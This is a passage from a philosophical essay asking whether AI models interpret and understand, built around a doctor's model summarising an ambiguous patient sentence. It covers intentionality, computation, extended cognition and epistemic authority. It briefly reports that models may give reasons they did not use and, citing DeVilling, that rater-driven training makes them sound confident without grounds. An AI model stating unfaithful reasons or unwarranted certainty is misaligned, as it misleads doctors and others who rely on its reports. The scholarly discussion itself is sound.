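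### Answering for a reading

Someone who interprets can answer for her reading. This could mean that she is responsive to reasons, or that others can hold her responsible, and critics of machine interpretation don't always separate the two. A seven-year-old who translates for her mother at the clinic isn't responsible for the result in the way a professional would be. Yet if she can say, "Mum means she stopped, because the box at home is still full," she has interpreted what her mother said. Interpreting therefore doesn't require responsibility in the full sense.

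Responsiveness to reasons is a fairer test, and models sometimes appear to pass it. Razeghi describes a loop between a person and a model in which the model may output a clarifying question before it answers. Suppose the doctor's model outputs, "Has the patient stopped taking the tablets, or does she take them for something other than headaches?" The model hasn't settled the meaning, so strictly it hasn't yet interpreted the sentence. But it has distinguished the two readings, and a careful interpreter would ask the same question if the form left the matter open. A program that output such a question for every sentence containing "not" and "because" would deserve much less credit.

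We can tell the difference by changing the evidence. If the form shows a prescription from yesterday, the model should favour the reading on which she takes the tablets. If the prescription is ten weeks old, it should favour the other reading, and if there is no date, it should ask. Changing the colour of the tablets should make no difference. Asking the model for its reasons is a weaker test because, as with Claude's addition, the reasons it gives may not be the ones it used. A model that passed the stronger test on many varied forms would meet the definition of interpreting for sentences of this kind, even if nothing was at stake for it.

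### Interpreting in another way

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational hermeneutics*, hold that generative AI systems "do" interpretation, though not as humans do it. They call these systems context machines, because each output depends on what fits the current context, and say they face three problems familiar from the humanities. Meaning is situated, so the patient's sentence would mean one thing in answer to "Why have you stopped your treatment?" and another in answer to "What are your tablets for?" It is plural, because communities with different frameworks can reach different but equally legitimate readings. It is also ambiguous, and since ambiguity may improve a poem, though not an admission form, resolving it isn't always the aim.

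Kommers and colleagues compare a transformer's attention mechanism to the hermeneutic circle because it updates the model's representation of each token based on the others. The comparison is looser than they suggest, because in most models that generate text, attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the prescription date comes at the end of the form, it doesn't change the model's representation of the earlier sentence about headaches, and the model can combine the two only from the date onward. It may still reach the right reading, but it doesn't go back to the sentence as the doctor did.

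They also treat the range of likely next tokens as a kind of plurality. But a model could divide its probability between "stopped" and "discontinued", which express the same reading. It could also put nearly all of it on "not", which could begin either "not taking her tablets" or "not for headaches", two different readings. Uncertainty about the next word is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has registered two meanings.

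Their practical advice doesn't depend on these comparisons. They want developers to test models over several exchanges, with the intended users and in the intended setting. Such a test could show whether doctors notice when a summary has removed an ambiguity, which a score for the summary alone would not show.

Razeghi asks how people should use models, not whether models understand. He treats a model's outputs as candidate readings, and reserves understanding in the hermeneutic sense for people who have a history and can be accountable. He worries mainly that users take a fluent output as the settled meaning without seeing the alternatives. One form of this is "interpretive collapse", in which a person and a model converge too soon on a single reading. Before any serious or hard-to-reverse decision, he would have them set out several readings, record the assumptions behind each, and link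 each to its evidence. A named person would then choose one, and any disagreement would stay on record.

For the patient's sentence, the model would give both readings, cite the prescription date to support one and the nifedipine entry to support the other, and leave the choice to the doctor. This is good advice, although Razeghi supports it with a conceptual argument, not a trial. His argument doesn't show that the model fails to interpret, because he reserves the stronger word for people by definition. Who should make the final choice of reading is also a separate question from who interprets. A junior doctor who presented two readings to her consultant this way would have done a good deal of interpreting, even though the consultant made the choice.

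### When selecting settles the meaning

In *How Much Can AI Understand?*, Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026) distinguish interpretation, the meaning that someone finally arrives at, from interpretive work, the process that leads to it. In their account, a system may do interpretive work by extracting pieces of information, ranking and connecting them, and presenting the result. The person then builds a case from this material and reaches the interpretation. They base this account on two studies of how experienced Wikipedia editors make sense of long, tangled discussions, the second of which used a prototype with LLM features.

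In their scheme, a summary that lightly condenses a discussion involves little interpretive work, while one that keeps only the points the system ranks as important involves more. As the system does more of this work, the reader does less and depends more on its judgment. Cho and colleagues warn that a selective summary can drop minority opinions, making a group appear to agree when it doesn't. It can also leave out who made an argument, which matters if the group tends to defer to that person.

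These risks make it doubtful that the system only prepares material for someone else to interpret. Ihde noticed something similar about instruments. According to Raj (2024) in *Digital hermeneutics*, Ihde held that technologies have a "magnification-reduction structure", meaning they bring out some aspects of the world and suppress others. A telescope enlarges the Moon and removes the surrounding sky from view. But the astronomer can look up from the telescope, and she knows what it leaves out.

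The doctor may not know what her summary leaves out. If the model highlights the patient's sentence on the original form, it directs her attention but leaves both readings open. If she sees only the model's summary, "Stopped blood-pressure tablets (headaches)", she has no second reading to consider. She can still interpret the summary, for instance by asking whether the tablets caused the headaches, but the model has already settled whether the patient takes them. Selecting therefore settles part of the meaning whenever it removes what a reader would need to see another possibility. This can happen at the earliest stage, where Cho and colleagues place only interpretive work.

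If a nurse had written the same line after reading the form, we would say she had interpreted the patient's sentence, perhaps wrongly. We should say the same of the model if a different prescription date would have changed its reading. If it would have output that line whatever the date, because sentences like the patient's usually have that meaning in its training text, it did not interpret the sentence, even though its output settled what the sentence meant for the doctor.

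Cho and colleagues recommend linking every summary to the original text and explaining why the system selected what it did. The link would let the doctor check the patient's exact words, but a short, confidently worded summary gives her little reason to click on it. Quoting the patient's sentence would make the summary a few words longer, and the doctor could then ask what the patient meant.

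## Whether human supervision is what makes a machine's work cognition

People are involved at almost every stage of what the doctor's model does. Some wrote the text it learned from, others ranked its answers, and the doctor reads its summaries and can overrule them. On one view, only the involvement of these people makes the model's work cognition, meaning mental work such as understanding, interpreting and reasoning. If this is right, no model by itself could interpret a patient's sentence, however well it responded to the evidence.

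### The argument and four claims behind it

The argument for this view goes roughly as follows:

1. Cognition requires states with content, which means states that are about something.
2. A machine's states have content only because people assign it, check it or read it.
3. Therefore, any cognition in a machine's work belongs to the people, or to the people and the machine together.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for a diagnosis, which has to be about a disease and a patient. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that a machine's intentionality is always derived, like a map's, and most of the dispute is about whether this is true.

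The word "supervision" can make premise 2 look better supported than it is. It covers labelling data, ranking answers, checking outputs and directing tasks, and someone who stresses the importance of this work could mean that it causes a machine's abilities, gives its states their content, justifies our trust in its outputs, or determines who is responsible for them. Only the claim about content supports premise 2.

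Suppose a teacher shows a pupil how to do long division and then marks his homework. Her teaching caused his ability. Her ticks give his parents a reason to trust his answers, and the school may hold her responsible if the whole class learns the method wrongly. But when he wrote that 156 ÷ 12 = 13, his thought was about those numbers, and would have been even if she had lost his homework before marking it.

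A defender of the argument can reply that the pupil has a mind, so his thoughts have content of their own, whereas the machine's states don't. That may be true, but then the pupil differs from the machine because he has a mind, and the fact that people supervise the machine is no evidence for premise 2.

One can therefore accept the other claims about the doctor's model and still reject premise 2. People's rankings did help produce its abilities. A colleague who reviews its diagnoses gives the hospital a reason to trust them, provided she would notice a mistake. Razeghi cites research on automation bias, in which people accept a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. He also holds that a model's outputs guide action only once a person adopts them, and he wants people to remain responsible for the judgment. A consultant is similarly responsible for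 her junior's diagnoses, but it doesn't follow that she thought of them and the junior didn't.

### What "949" owes to the people who labelled the pictures

The most concrete support for premise 2 comes from image classifiers such as the one that assigns a photograph to "class 949". The number 949 stands for strawberries only because of how people built ImageNet, the collection of pictures on which the classifier trained. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups nouns by meaning, and searched the web for pictures to fit each one. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), they then used workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, for a second step of labelling. The first release had some three million pictures in about 5,000 categories.

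If someone swapped two rows in the list of category names, so that 949 stood for oranges, the classifier would still output 949 for a picture of a strawberry, but the answer would be wrong. As with the drinks machine moved to Panama, nothing inside the classifier would have changed.

But the labels don't determine everything. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) examined the four neurons most relevant to strawberries in one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. Unripe strawberries and black-and-white pictures of strawberries did not activate one of these neurons, and the network often misclassified them. The neuron apparently responds to something like redness. Nobody designed the network to detect red, and the neuron would respond the same way if the list of labels were lost. The labels explain why misclassifying a green strawberry is a mistake,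 but people had to investigate the neuron to find out what it responded to. They would not have needed to if its content were simply whatever the labellers assigned.

An LLM's outputs are already words, so the reader's contribution is easier to overlook. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but only an Egyptologist who sees the copy finds any meaning in it. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious LLM wouldn't necessarily mean anything by its words, because it would also need commitments to how things are, which could be right or wrong for the model itself. He thinks current LLMs have none, and that their outputs seem meaningful because readers project meaning onto them. The philosopher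 Luciano Floridi similarly regards these systems as able to act without intelligence, so that their text means nothing until someone reads it.

A person can copy hieroglyphs without meaning anything by them, but the copier is a poor comparison for the doctor's model. He would draw the same signs whatever was wrong with the patient, whereas the model's answer changes with her symptoms. Krzanowski points out that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would also be fluent, so fluency isn't enough for meaning. But such a model couldn't sensibly revise a diagnosis when the doctor changed one of the findings.

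Krzanowski's conclusion is also weaker than premise 2. He doesn't rule out that standards of right and wrong could emerge from a sufficiently complex organisation, and denies only that current LLMs have such an organisation. He thinks human feedback may improve a model's outputs, but that it can't supply what is missing and doesn't give the model any intentionality.

### A wall that runs WordStar

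A defender of premise 2 can accept as a physical fact that the neuron responds to red, and still say that people add the idea that it represents or computes anything. Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) gives the best-known argument for this. His earlier Chinese room argument was meant to show that a program's form isn't sufficient for content. He now argued that the machine doesn't even have that form until someone interprets it as having one.

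He mentions Block's example of a circuit in which 4 volts stands for one binary digit and 7 volts for the other. Suppose the circuit outputs 7 volts when both inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. An engineer who reads 7 volts as 1 and 4 volts as 0 will say it computes AND, since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. Another engineer, who reads 7 volts as 0 and 4 volts as 1, will say it computes OR, since it gives 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The voltages alone don't make either engineer wrong.

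Searle thought that, by the usual definition of computation, even a wall is running WordStar, an early word processor. The wall's molecules move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements must match the program's structure. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain might run.

He granted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between a program's states, but he thought this wouldn't solve the deeper problem. A carburettor has to produce certain physical effects, so it can't be made out of pigeons. A computer can be made of almost anything, because someone makes it a computer by treating its states as symbols. He compared this with finding a chair-shaped object in nature, which functions as a chair only for someone who uses it or regards it as one. The user of an ordinary computer supplies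 the interpretation, and the system that does the calculation includes both the user and the machine.

Hilary Putnam had published a more detailed argument in 1988, which Chalmers (1996) sets out step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an abstract machine that only alternates between two states, A and B. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. One can therefore divide the seven minutes into seven stages and call the rock's condition A in the odd-numbered stages and B in the others. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, as the machine requires. The same method works for any other sequence, so if running the right program were enough for having a mind, the rock would have one.

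The idea has returned in debates about AI. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner argues that computation is a description that depends on a "mapmaker", a conscious being who divides continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. He is arguing against the claim that a program could be conscious, not that it could understand, but his reasoning would also support premise 2. In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Bishop traces Lerchner's point back to Searle and to Floridi's work on levels of abstraction, which are choices about which features of a system to observe. Bishop argues that even if a description has to fit the machine's real mechanism, someone still has to decide where the system ends and which of its states count as the same.

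These arguments give supervision a much smaller role than the view they are supposed to support does. If Searle is right, a machine computes only if someone treats it as a computer, and its engineers do that whether or not anyone labels its data or checks its answers. A model running overnight unsupervised would compute in the same sense as one whose every word is read by a doctor.

### What the rock would have done

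Chalmers replies that running a program takes more than going through the right sequence of states. The machine must also be one that would have responded correctly if things had gone differently. Putnam's grouping doesn't ensure that the rock would still have gone from A to B if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. If the program also has rules for states C and D, which it didn't reach in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

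A forum post, *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, adds a simpler objection. Engineers decide which voltages in a processor count as 0 and 1 before anyone runs a program, and the scheme stays the same for every program. For the rock, someone who already knows what the program should have done has to work out the scheme afterwards. The doctor can type new symptoms into a computer and read the diagnosis using the existing scheme, but she would need to know the diagnosis already to read it from a rock.

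Chalmers then found that his first reply was too weak. An object that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets his conditions for every program that takes no input. The clock supplies a dependable series of different states, and the unused settings of the dial can stand for the states the program didn't reach. He therefore added that a program's states must have parts that affect one another, and that each part must correspond to a separate region of the machine. Real computers meet this condition through their memory cells, but rocks don't meet it.

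Some strange systems still pass the test, but they would have to be impossibly large. If a program's states have three parts, a false implementation triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers regards the fact that such systems pass as a flaw in his definition, though no realistic machine could pass this way.

Chalmers also grants that computation depends on observers in a weak sense, because most systems run more than one program and people can choose which to describe. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, thinks this is still a problem for anyone who says that running the right program is enough for a mind, because one physical system might then have several minds. Chalmers accepts that a powerful computer running two complex AI programs at once might have two minds.

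The circuit with two readings shows how much this weaker dependence leaves to the observer. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), a reply to Lerchner, concedes that the symbols people assign to a machine depend on the observer, but argues that the machine's causal organisation doesn't. One engineer reads the circuit as AND and the other as OR, but if one input is at 7 volts and they raise the other from 4 to 7, the output rises to 7. Similarly, suppressing the features researchers labelled "preeclampsia" would have changed Claude's answer even if they had labelled them "gallstones".

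This defeats the idea that a machine's organisation exists only in how its users interpret it, but it doesn't show that the organisation is about anything. Searle could say that the circuit and Claude are like naturally occurring chairs, with a real structure that gets its function only from people. Yet he also thought that hearts pump blood whatever anyone calls it. If training preserves an internal state because it carries information about preeclampsia, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, that state may be more like a heart than a chair. Deciding whether it is requires a theory of content, which the examples of the wall and the rock don't provide.

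### Whether human thoughts also depend on interpretation

Another objection, based on Daniel Dennett's view of the mind, is that premise 2 proves too much. Someone who plays chess against a computer usually can't predict its moves from its code. She does better by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so will take her queen if she leaves it undefended. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and thought that we take it towards one another all the time. In his view, something has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and people have beliefs in this sense too. So if content that depends on interpretation can't support cognition, humans don't have cognition either.

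Searle would answer that the doctor's thoughts are about preeclampsia without anyone having to interpret them. This is a reasonable answer, so Dennett's objection won't persuade someone who already believes in original intentionality. But the objection does raise a problem for anyone who hopes to explain all content as the result of people's interpretation. Interpreting is itself a thought with content, so if every such thought needed an interpreter, the interpreter's thoughts would need another, and so on without end.

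There are two obvious ways to stop this regress. Searle says that some thoughts have content without interpretation. Dennett denies that content requires anyone to be interpreting at the time, because the patterns in behaviour that make the intentional stance successful exist whether or not anyone notices them, so a machine that behaved in the right way would have beliefs even if nobody had ever thought about it. Searle could hold that the machine's states have only the content that people give them, but to establish this he has to appeal to special causal powers of brains, which he couldn't specify. A supervisor's presence doesn't explain why something counts as cognition on either view.

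### AlphaZero and a diagnosis that nobody reads

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess without studying any human games. Its developers gave it the rules, and it played against itself. After a game, the training procedure adjusted its network so that the network's estimates of who would win came closer to the actual result. Nobody labelled the positions as good or bad, and AlphaZero used the estimates to choose its moves without needing anyone to read them.

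AlphaZero's estimates therefore pose a problem for premise 2. An estimate could be wrong about a position that no person had seen, and the result of the game, not a teacher's opinion, would correct it. A defender of the premise can reply that people chose chess, wrote the rules and decided to reward winning. But people also invented the rules that a grandmaster follows, and her thoughts about a position are still her own.

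AlphaZero shows that a machine can acquire states that work very much like judgments without anyone labelling or checking them. If those states lack content, the reason must be something other than the absence of human supervision. Krzanowski could still object that AlphaZero has no commitment to the truth of its estimates, so the case doesn't prove that a machine's states can have content of their own. It is also less useful for thinking about an LLM, which learned from human writing and couldn't have discovered preeclampsia through self-play.

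Suppose the hospital gives an LLM the same patient's findings twice, with settings that guarantee the same calculation each time. In the first run, the doctor reads the word "preeclampsia" and agrees. In the second, the output goes into an archive that nobody opens. If a state had content only once someone had read its result, the first run would contain a diagnosis and the second wouldn't, although the model did the same thing both times. If an auditor opened the archive a year later, the second run would only then contain a diagnosis, a year after it had finished.

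The obvious way to avoid this is to require only that someone could read the output, since even an unopened letter means something. The output's meaning would then depend on possible readers but not on a supervisor, because many people could read the English word "preeclampsia" whether or not anyone supervises the model.

The unread output can also have effects. If the hospital lets the model order blood tests, the laboratory may test a sample before anyone reads the order. Floridi could say that the order was still meaningless to the machine, and its effects alone don't refute him, since a falling tile can send someone to hospital without meaning anything. But the model, unlike the tile, did something that fitted the patient's condition. It ordered a test appropriate for suspected preeclampsia because of the findings in its prompt, and someone who says that its states have no content still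 has to explain why the test fits the findings.

An argument about consciousness casts doubt on the idea that a checker who does nothing still matters because she would have stepped in if the model had gone wrong. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion, on which every open physical system goes through the same states as a given program does on one particular run. He denies that what a system would have done can make the difference to whether it has a mind. Chalmers mentions a related worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. If a connection in a machine plays no part in a particular run, it is hard to see how blocking it could remove the machine's experience during that run. A checker who doesn't intervene is much like an unused connection. So someone who relies on Putnam's rock to defend premise 2, and on Bishop's argument to defend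 the rock, can't easily say that the checker's presence turns the run into cognition.

Chalmers would allow unused possibilities to matter, because he thinks a film of someone's life goes through the same stages as the life but isn't a cognitive system. On his view, the model and its checker might together form a more capable system than the model alone. But the model itself would respond to different findings in the same way in both runs, so the checker's presence doesn't change whether the model understands the case. If she intervenes, say, by telling the model that a scan shows gallstones, and it revises its answer, the result depends on both of them.

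### Treating the doctor and the model as one unit

The argument's conclusion allows that the cognition might belong to the pair. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a similar idea about people and their tools, which philosophers call extended cognition. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas Inga, who wants to go to the same museum, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

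Edwin Hutchins applied a related idea to groups. On the naval ship he studied in the 1980s, some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down, and another plotted the ship's position on a chart. Hutchins held that the team and its instruments worked out where the ship was, even though no single member did all the work. This is distributed cognition, which resembles what Chen and colleagues call a distributed system.

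Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that connecting something to a thinker doesn't make it part of her thinking. A mathematician's pencil doesn't do mathematics, even if she needs it to solve a problem. They also hold that cognition requires content that isn't derived, so they wouldn't count the words in Otto's notebook as part of his cognition, because their meaning comes from people. If they are right and premise 2 is true, the doctor does all the thinking and the model is only a tool, like the pencil. Someone who accepts premise 2 but prefers to credit the pair must say that derived content can be part of cognition when it is joined to a person whose thoughts have original content. That position is consistent, but it implies that the person matters because she has a mind, and she would matter just as much if she used the model without supervising it.

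Close supervision makes the doctor and her model less like Otto and his notebook. Clark and Chalmers stress that Otto normally trusts what he reads there at once, as Inga trusts her memory. If he rang the museum every time to check the address, the notebook would seem more like a source he consults than part of his memory. By this standard, a doctor who accepts the model's diagnoses without checking them comes closer to extending her mind than one who checks each diagnosis and so uses the model as a separate source.

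Hutchins's sailors are a better model for supervised work, because members of a team can check one another's results. But each sailor also thinks individually. A team's success in working out the ship's position doesn't show that the sailor who took the bearings was a mere instrument, or that the chart understood anything. So even if the doctor and her model form a cognitive unit, the model could be more like the sailor or more like the chart.

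### How much supervision AI research had in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were giving models research tasks that take a person hours, and had begun publishing figures on how much help the models needed. In September, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led what. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

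These figures are evidence about how the companies divide the work. They also bear on trust, because a system that often needs help to succeed probably shouldn't work alone. But Anthropic's figure depends on what its models counted as leading, and outsiders can't easily check those ratings. OpenAI's covers only the tasks that succeeded. An intervention might mean suggesting the idea that solved the problem or just restarting a crashed program, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish the two.

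The figures are much weaker evidence about cognition. Suppose two models each finish a six-hour task and get the same result, one after three corrections and the other after none. If supervision were what made their work cognition, the model that needed no corrections would have done less cognition, or none. Most people would say it had done more of the thinking. A defender of the argument could reply that how often people step in doesn't matter, since someone set the task and someone will read the result. But then a fall in the number of interventions is no evidence for or against the argument.

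Needing little help does not show that a model understands its work, either, since a thermostat can run for years untouched. Finding out who did the thinking in one of OpenAI's long tasks would require examining what people contributed when they stepped in, then testing whether the model could manage a similar problem without that contribution.

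## Who decides what an output means

If the doctor asks her patient what she meant by "I'm not taking the tablets because of the headaches", the patient's answer that she stopped them last month normally settles the matter. It is harder to settle what the model's summary of the form means. Suppose the summary reads "Stopped blood-pressure tablets (headaches)", and the doctor wonders whether the patient stopped the tablets herself or another doctor took her off them. She could ask the company that made the model, a colleague who has read the same summary, the model itself, or a researcher who can examine the model's internal workings, but it isn't obvious that any of them has the authority to say what the summary means.

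### Meaning, belief and action

Someone has interpretive authority over a text if she has the standing to settle, for others, what it means or what they are to take it to mean. The patient has this authority over her own sentence, so her pharmacist can't overrule her about what she meant. But he knows far more than she does about the cause of her headaches, and on that subject she lacks epistemic authority, which is a standing that gives others reason to believe what one says. A person can also have the power to act on a reading without having interpretive authority. A night nurse who sees only the summary may give or withhold the evening dose because of how he reads one word, and his reading will have consequences even if it is wrong and nobody gave him the standing to settle anything.

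A person or institution can have the authority to say what a text means either because they know its meaning or because they get to decide it. When the patient explains her sentence, she reports a meaning it already had. A hospital creates a meaning when it tells its staff, "In summaries, 'stopped' will mean that the patient stopped on her own", as a journal does when it tells contributors what "billion" means in its pages. The hospital's announcement settles how staff should read later summaries, but it can't change what happened to this patient's tablets.

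### When an authority's word replaces one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained authority with the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator weighs the reasons on each side and decides. They should then act on her decision instead of weighing the same reasons again, since otherwise there would have been little point in asking her. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea, which philosophers call pre-emption, to belief. On her view, an epistemic authority's word gives me a reason that replaces my own reasons rather than adding to them.

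The main argument for pre-emption appeals to track records. Suppose a specialist nurse reads sentences like the patient's correctly 90% of the time, and the doctor 70% of the time. Each sentence has two possible readings, and the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. Out of 100 sentences, they will disagree on about 34, and the nurse will be right on 27 of those and the doctor on seven. If the doctor always defers to the nurse, she will be right about 90 times. If she keeps her own reading in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right about 80 times.

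But the argument assumes that the doctor can't tell which disagreements she is right about. In a few, she may have seen something the nurse hasn't, such as a full box of tablets in the patient's bag. If she can recognise four of the seven disagreements she is right about, and overrules the nurse only in those, she will be right 94 times.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether AI outputs should replace a user's own reasons in this way. He sees the attraction, since some systems are more accurate than experts in narrow fields and don't get tired. But users may wrongly assume that a system with an excellent record has already accounted for what they know. A system that selects what people read can also keep them from seeing evidence against it. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output has no reasons left if the output is wrong.

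Lange therefore proposes that users combine an AI system's output with their own reasons. He would have the doctor withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations: the question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has evidence that the system plausibly didn't use. Otherwise she defers, so in an ordinary case the output still replaces her judgment. The proposal looks more like pre-emption with four exceptions than like weighing. That may be acceptable, because the full box of tablets is the kind of evidence that the last exception covers.

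### Whether an AI system can be an authority

On the usual definition, an epistemic authority knows or understands more than the people who defer to her, so she must have beliefs. Mizrahi (2025) explains in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that the philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks this creates a dilemma, because people rely on LLMs much as they rely on experts, yet LLMs seem to lack beliefs. One could deny that LLMs are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition, as Hauswald does. On his account, deferring to an LLM means treating its outputs as indicators of truth strong enough to justify believing what they suggest.

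Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age. This seems right, and it raises a problem for pre-emption. Someone who guesses from a tree's height that it is 60 years old, and then counts 80 rings in its stump, will drop her guess altogether. People often let good instruments replace their own reasons, so replacement can't distinguish an authority from an instrument.

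Bell suggests leaving the definition alone and treating an AI system like a human witness whenever the differences don't affect the question. For example, a doctor choosing between two systems can ask what she would ask about two experts, such as whether their records are good, whether others agree with them, and whether anything has biased them. This advice is useful for deciding whom to believe but less useful for deciding what an output means, because we would ask a human witness what she meant, and whether a model can answer that question is part of the dispute.

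Mizrahi argues for two reasons that LLMs don't deserve the respect we give to authorities. One is that their outputs may be bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. But such outputs can still be reliable. Sailors can rely on a tide table because of how someone calculated it, even if the printer doesn't care whether it is correct. Mizrahi's other reason is that LLMs can't take responsibility for their outputs. This may be a stronger objection to giving them interpretive authority than to giving them epistemic authority. A botanist can reasonably accept a dead colleague's identification of a plant, although nobody can now hold the colleague to account. But someone who decides how a whole ward will read a summary should be there to answer for it if that reading does harm.

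Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, also deny that AI systems can be experts, arguing that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities these systems lack. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a medical-ethics institute at the University of Zurich, they allow AI systems only a weak authority in certain contexts. But they think that when a person successfully makes a system part of her own work, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority.

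The hybrid of doctor and model is a plausible authority for the patient, who can defer to both together. It doesn't help the doctor, who is part of the hybrid and still has to decide how far to trust the model. The argument against treating the model alone as an authority also depends on the model having no understanding, which is doubtful for narrow tasks where researchers have found a sound method inside a model.

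*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts authorities with instruments such as clocks and calculators, which have no expertise or judgment and are trusted because of their design, calibration and past performance. Yet it allows that an AI tool can be a legitimate authority for a limited task, such as summarising articles, if its user understands what it can and can't do and checks the summary against the originals. This is a much weaker notion of authority than Zagzebski's, because a source that users must always check doesn't replace their own reasons.

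### What the makers meant

The makers of some machines can say what an output means. For example, a station's departure board might show "Delayed" whenever a train is more than five minutes late, because someone wrote that rule. The rule wasn't written with any particular train in mind, but a passenger who wonders whether a train three minutes late counts as "Delayed" can ask the company that runs the board.

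The developers of an LLM can't answer the doctor's question in this way. They chose the training text and the kinds of answer to reward, so they can say they wanted its summaries to be short and accurate. But they didn't write a rule for the word "stopped", and they had never heard of the patient. If the doctor rang an engineer, he would have to read the summary and the form, just as she could. He might retrain the model to use "stopped" only when patients give up a drug on their own, but that would settle the meaning of later summaries, not the one on her screen.

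Developers have more influence over how confident a sentence sounds. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that raters tend to prefer confident, complete answers to admissions of ignorance, so training on their rankings produces models that sound sure whether or not they have grounds to be. He imagines a model that gives fifty answers with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But it states all fifty without qualification, so a reader who believes them all will be wrong 15 times.

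Raters mark down the errors they notice, so DeVilling goes too far when he says that truth plays no part in what this training rewards. But his example shows why the model's tone is hard to interpret. If a colleague writes "Stopped tablets" without "probably", the doctor can infer that the colleague was fairly sure, whereas the model may leave out "probably" only because raters liked answers without it.

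Gunkel, in *AI Signals The Death Of The Author*, asks whether the author of an LLM's text is the algorithm, the person who typed the prompt, or both. The doctor asked for the summary to learn about the patient, so she can't have meant by it that the patient had stopped taking her tablets. But if she copies that line into the patient's record and signs it, she is telling her colleagues that the patient has stopped, and they can ask her what she meant.

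### A poem left by the waves

If nobody meant anything by the summary, one might conclude that it has no meaning. The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels defended a general claim of this kind in *Against Theory* (1982). They imagine someone walking along a beach who finds marks in the sand that spell out the first verse of a Wordsworth poem. She can read the verse without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes over the sand and leaves the second verse as it draws back. She now has to suppose either that some being is writing, perhaps the sea itself, or that the marks are an accident. If they are an accident, Knapp and Michaels say, they only look like words. On their view, a text's meaning is what its author intended.

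Unlike the accidental marks in the sand, the model's summary depends on what it describes. If the patient had written that her doctor had taken her off the tablets, the model would probably have produced a different line. Training also keeps the model's use of words close to that of people who write English. So a reader can use the summary as information about the form without first deciding whether the model meant anything by it. Knapp and Michaels could accept this and still refuse to call it meaning, since smoke is informative too, but the summary, unlike smoke, follows the conventions of a language.

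The French critic Roland Barthes argued in 1967 that readers should stop looking to authors for a text's meaning. He wrote that a text's unity "lies not in its origin but in its destination", by which he meant the reader. Gunkel thinks LLMs prove Barthes right. He argues that the idea of an author who authorises a text and answers for it is a modern European invention, which copyright law strengthened after printing made copies cheap. Text from an LLM has no such person behind it, he says, but it can still have meaning, because meaning arises when people read. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel adds that LLMs mark the limits of one conception of writing, not the end of writing itself.

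The history of copyright explains why we want to know who owns a text and who answers for it. It doesn't show that intentions are irrelevant to meaning, since people presumably asked each other "What do you mean?" long before the printing press. Gunkel also points out that his readers can't be sure a human wrote his essay. But not knowing who wrote a text doesn't imply that nobody meant anything by it, since the writer of an anonymous letter still meant something.

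Even if readers supply the meaning of an output, they can get it wrong. Suppose the night nurse takes "Stopped blood-pressure tablets" to mean that the patient has never taken any. He has misread it, because in English nobody can stop something she never started. He would also be wrong to take the line as an instruction to him, since it appears in a summary of what the patient wrote. The conventions of English and the setting rule out these readings without reference to an author.

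An AI-written summary of a patient's form can have more than one reading. If it says that the patient "stopped" a drug, this can mean that the patient gave it up or that a doctor ended it. If a nurse had written the line, her intention would have decided which she meant. With a model, there may be no comparable fact to decide it. The form can show which reading is true of the patient, but that doesn't show which one the summary expressed. So a text without an author may have no single right reading, even though some readings of it can be wrong.

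Reading an output also doesn't give anyone the authority to decide what it means. If the doctor and the nurse disagree about the line, neither can settle its meaning for the other without some further standing, such as better evidence or a role assigned by the hospital.

### Asking the model what it meant

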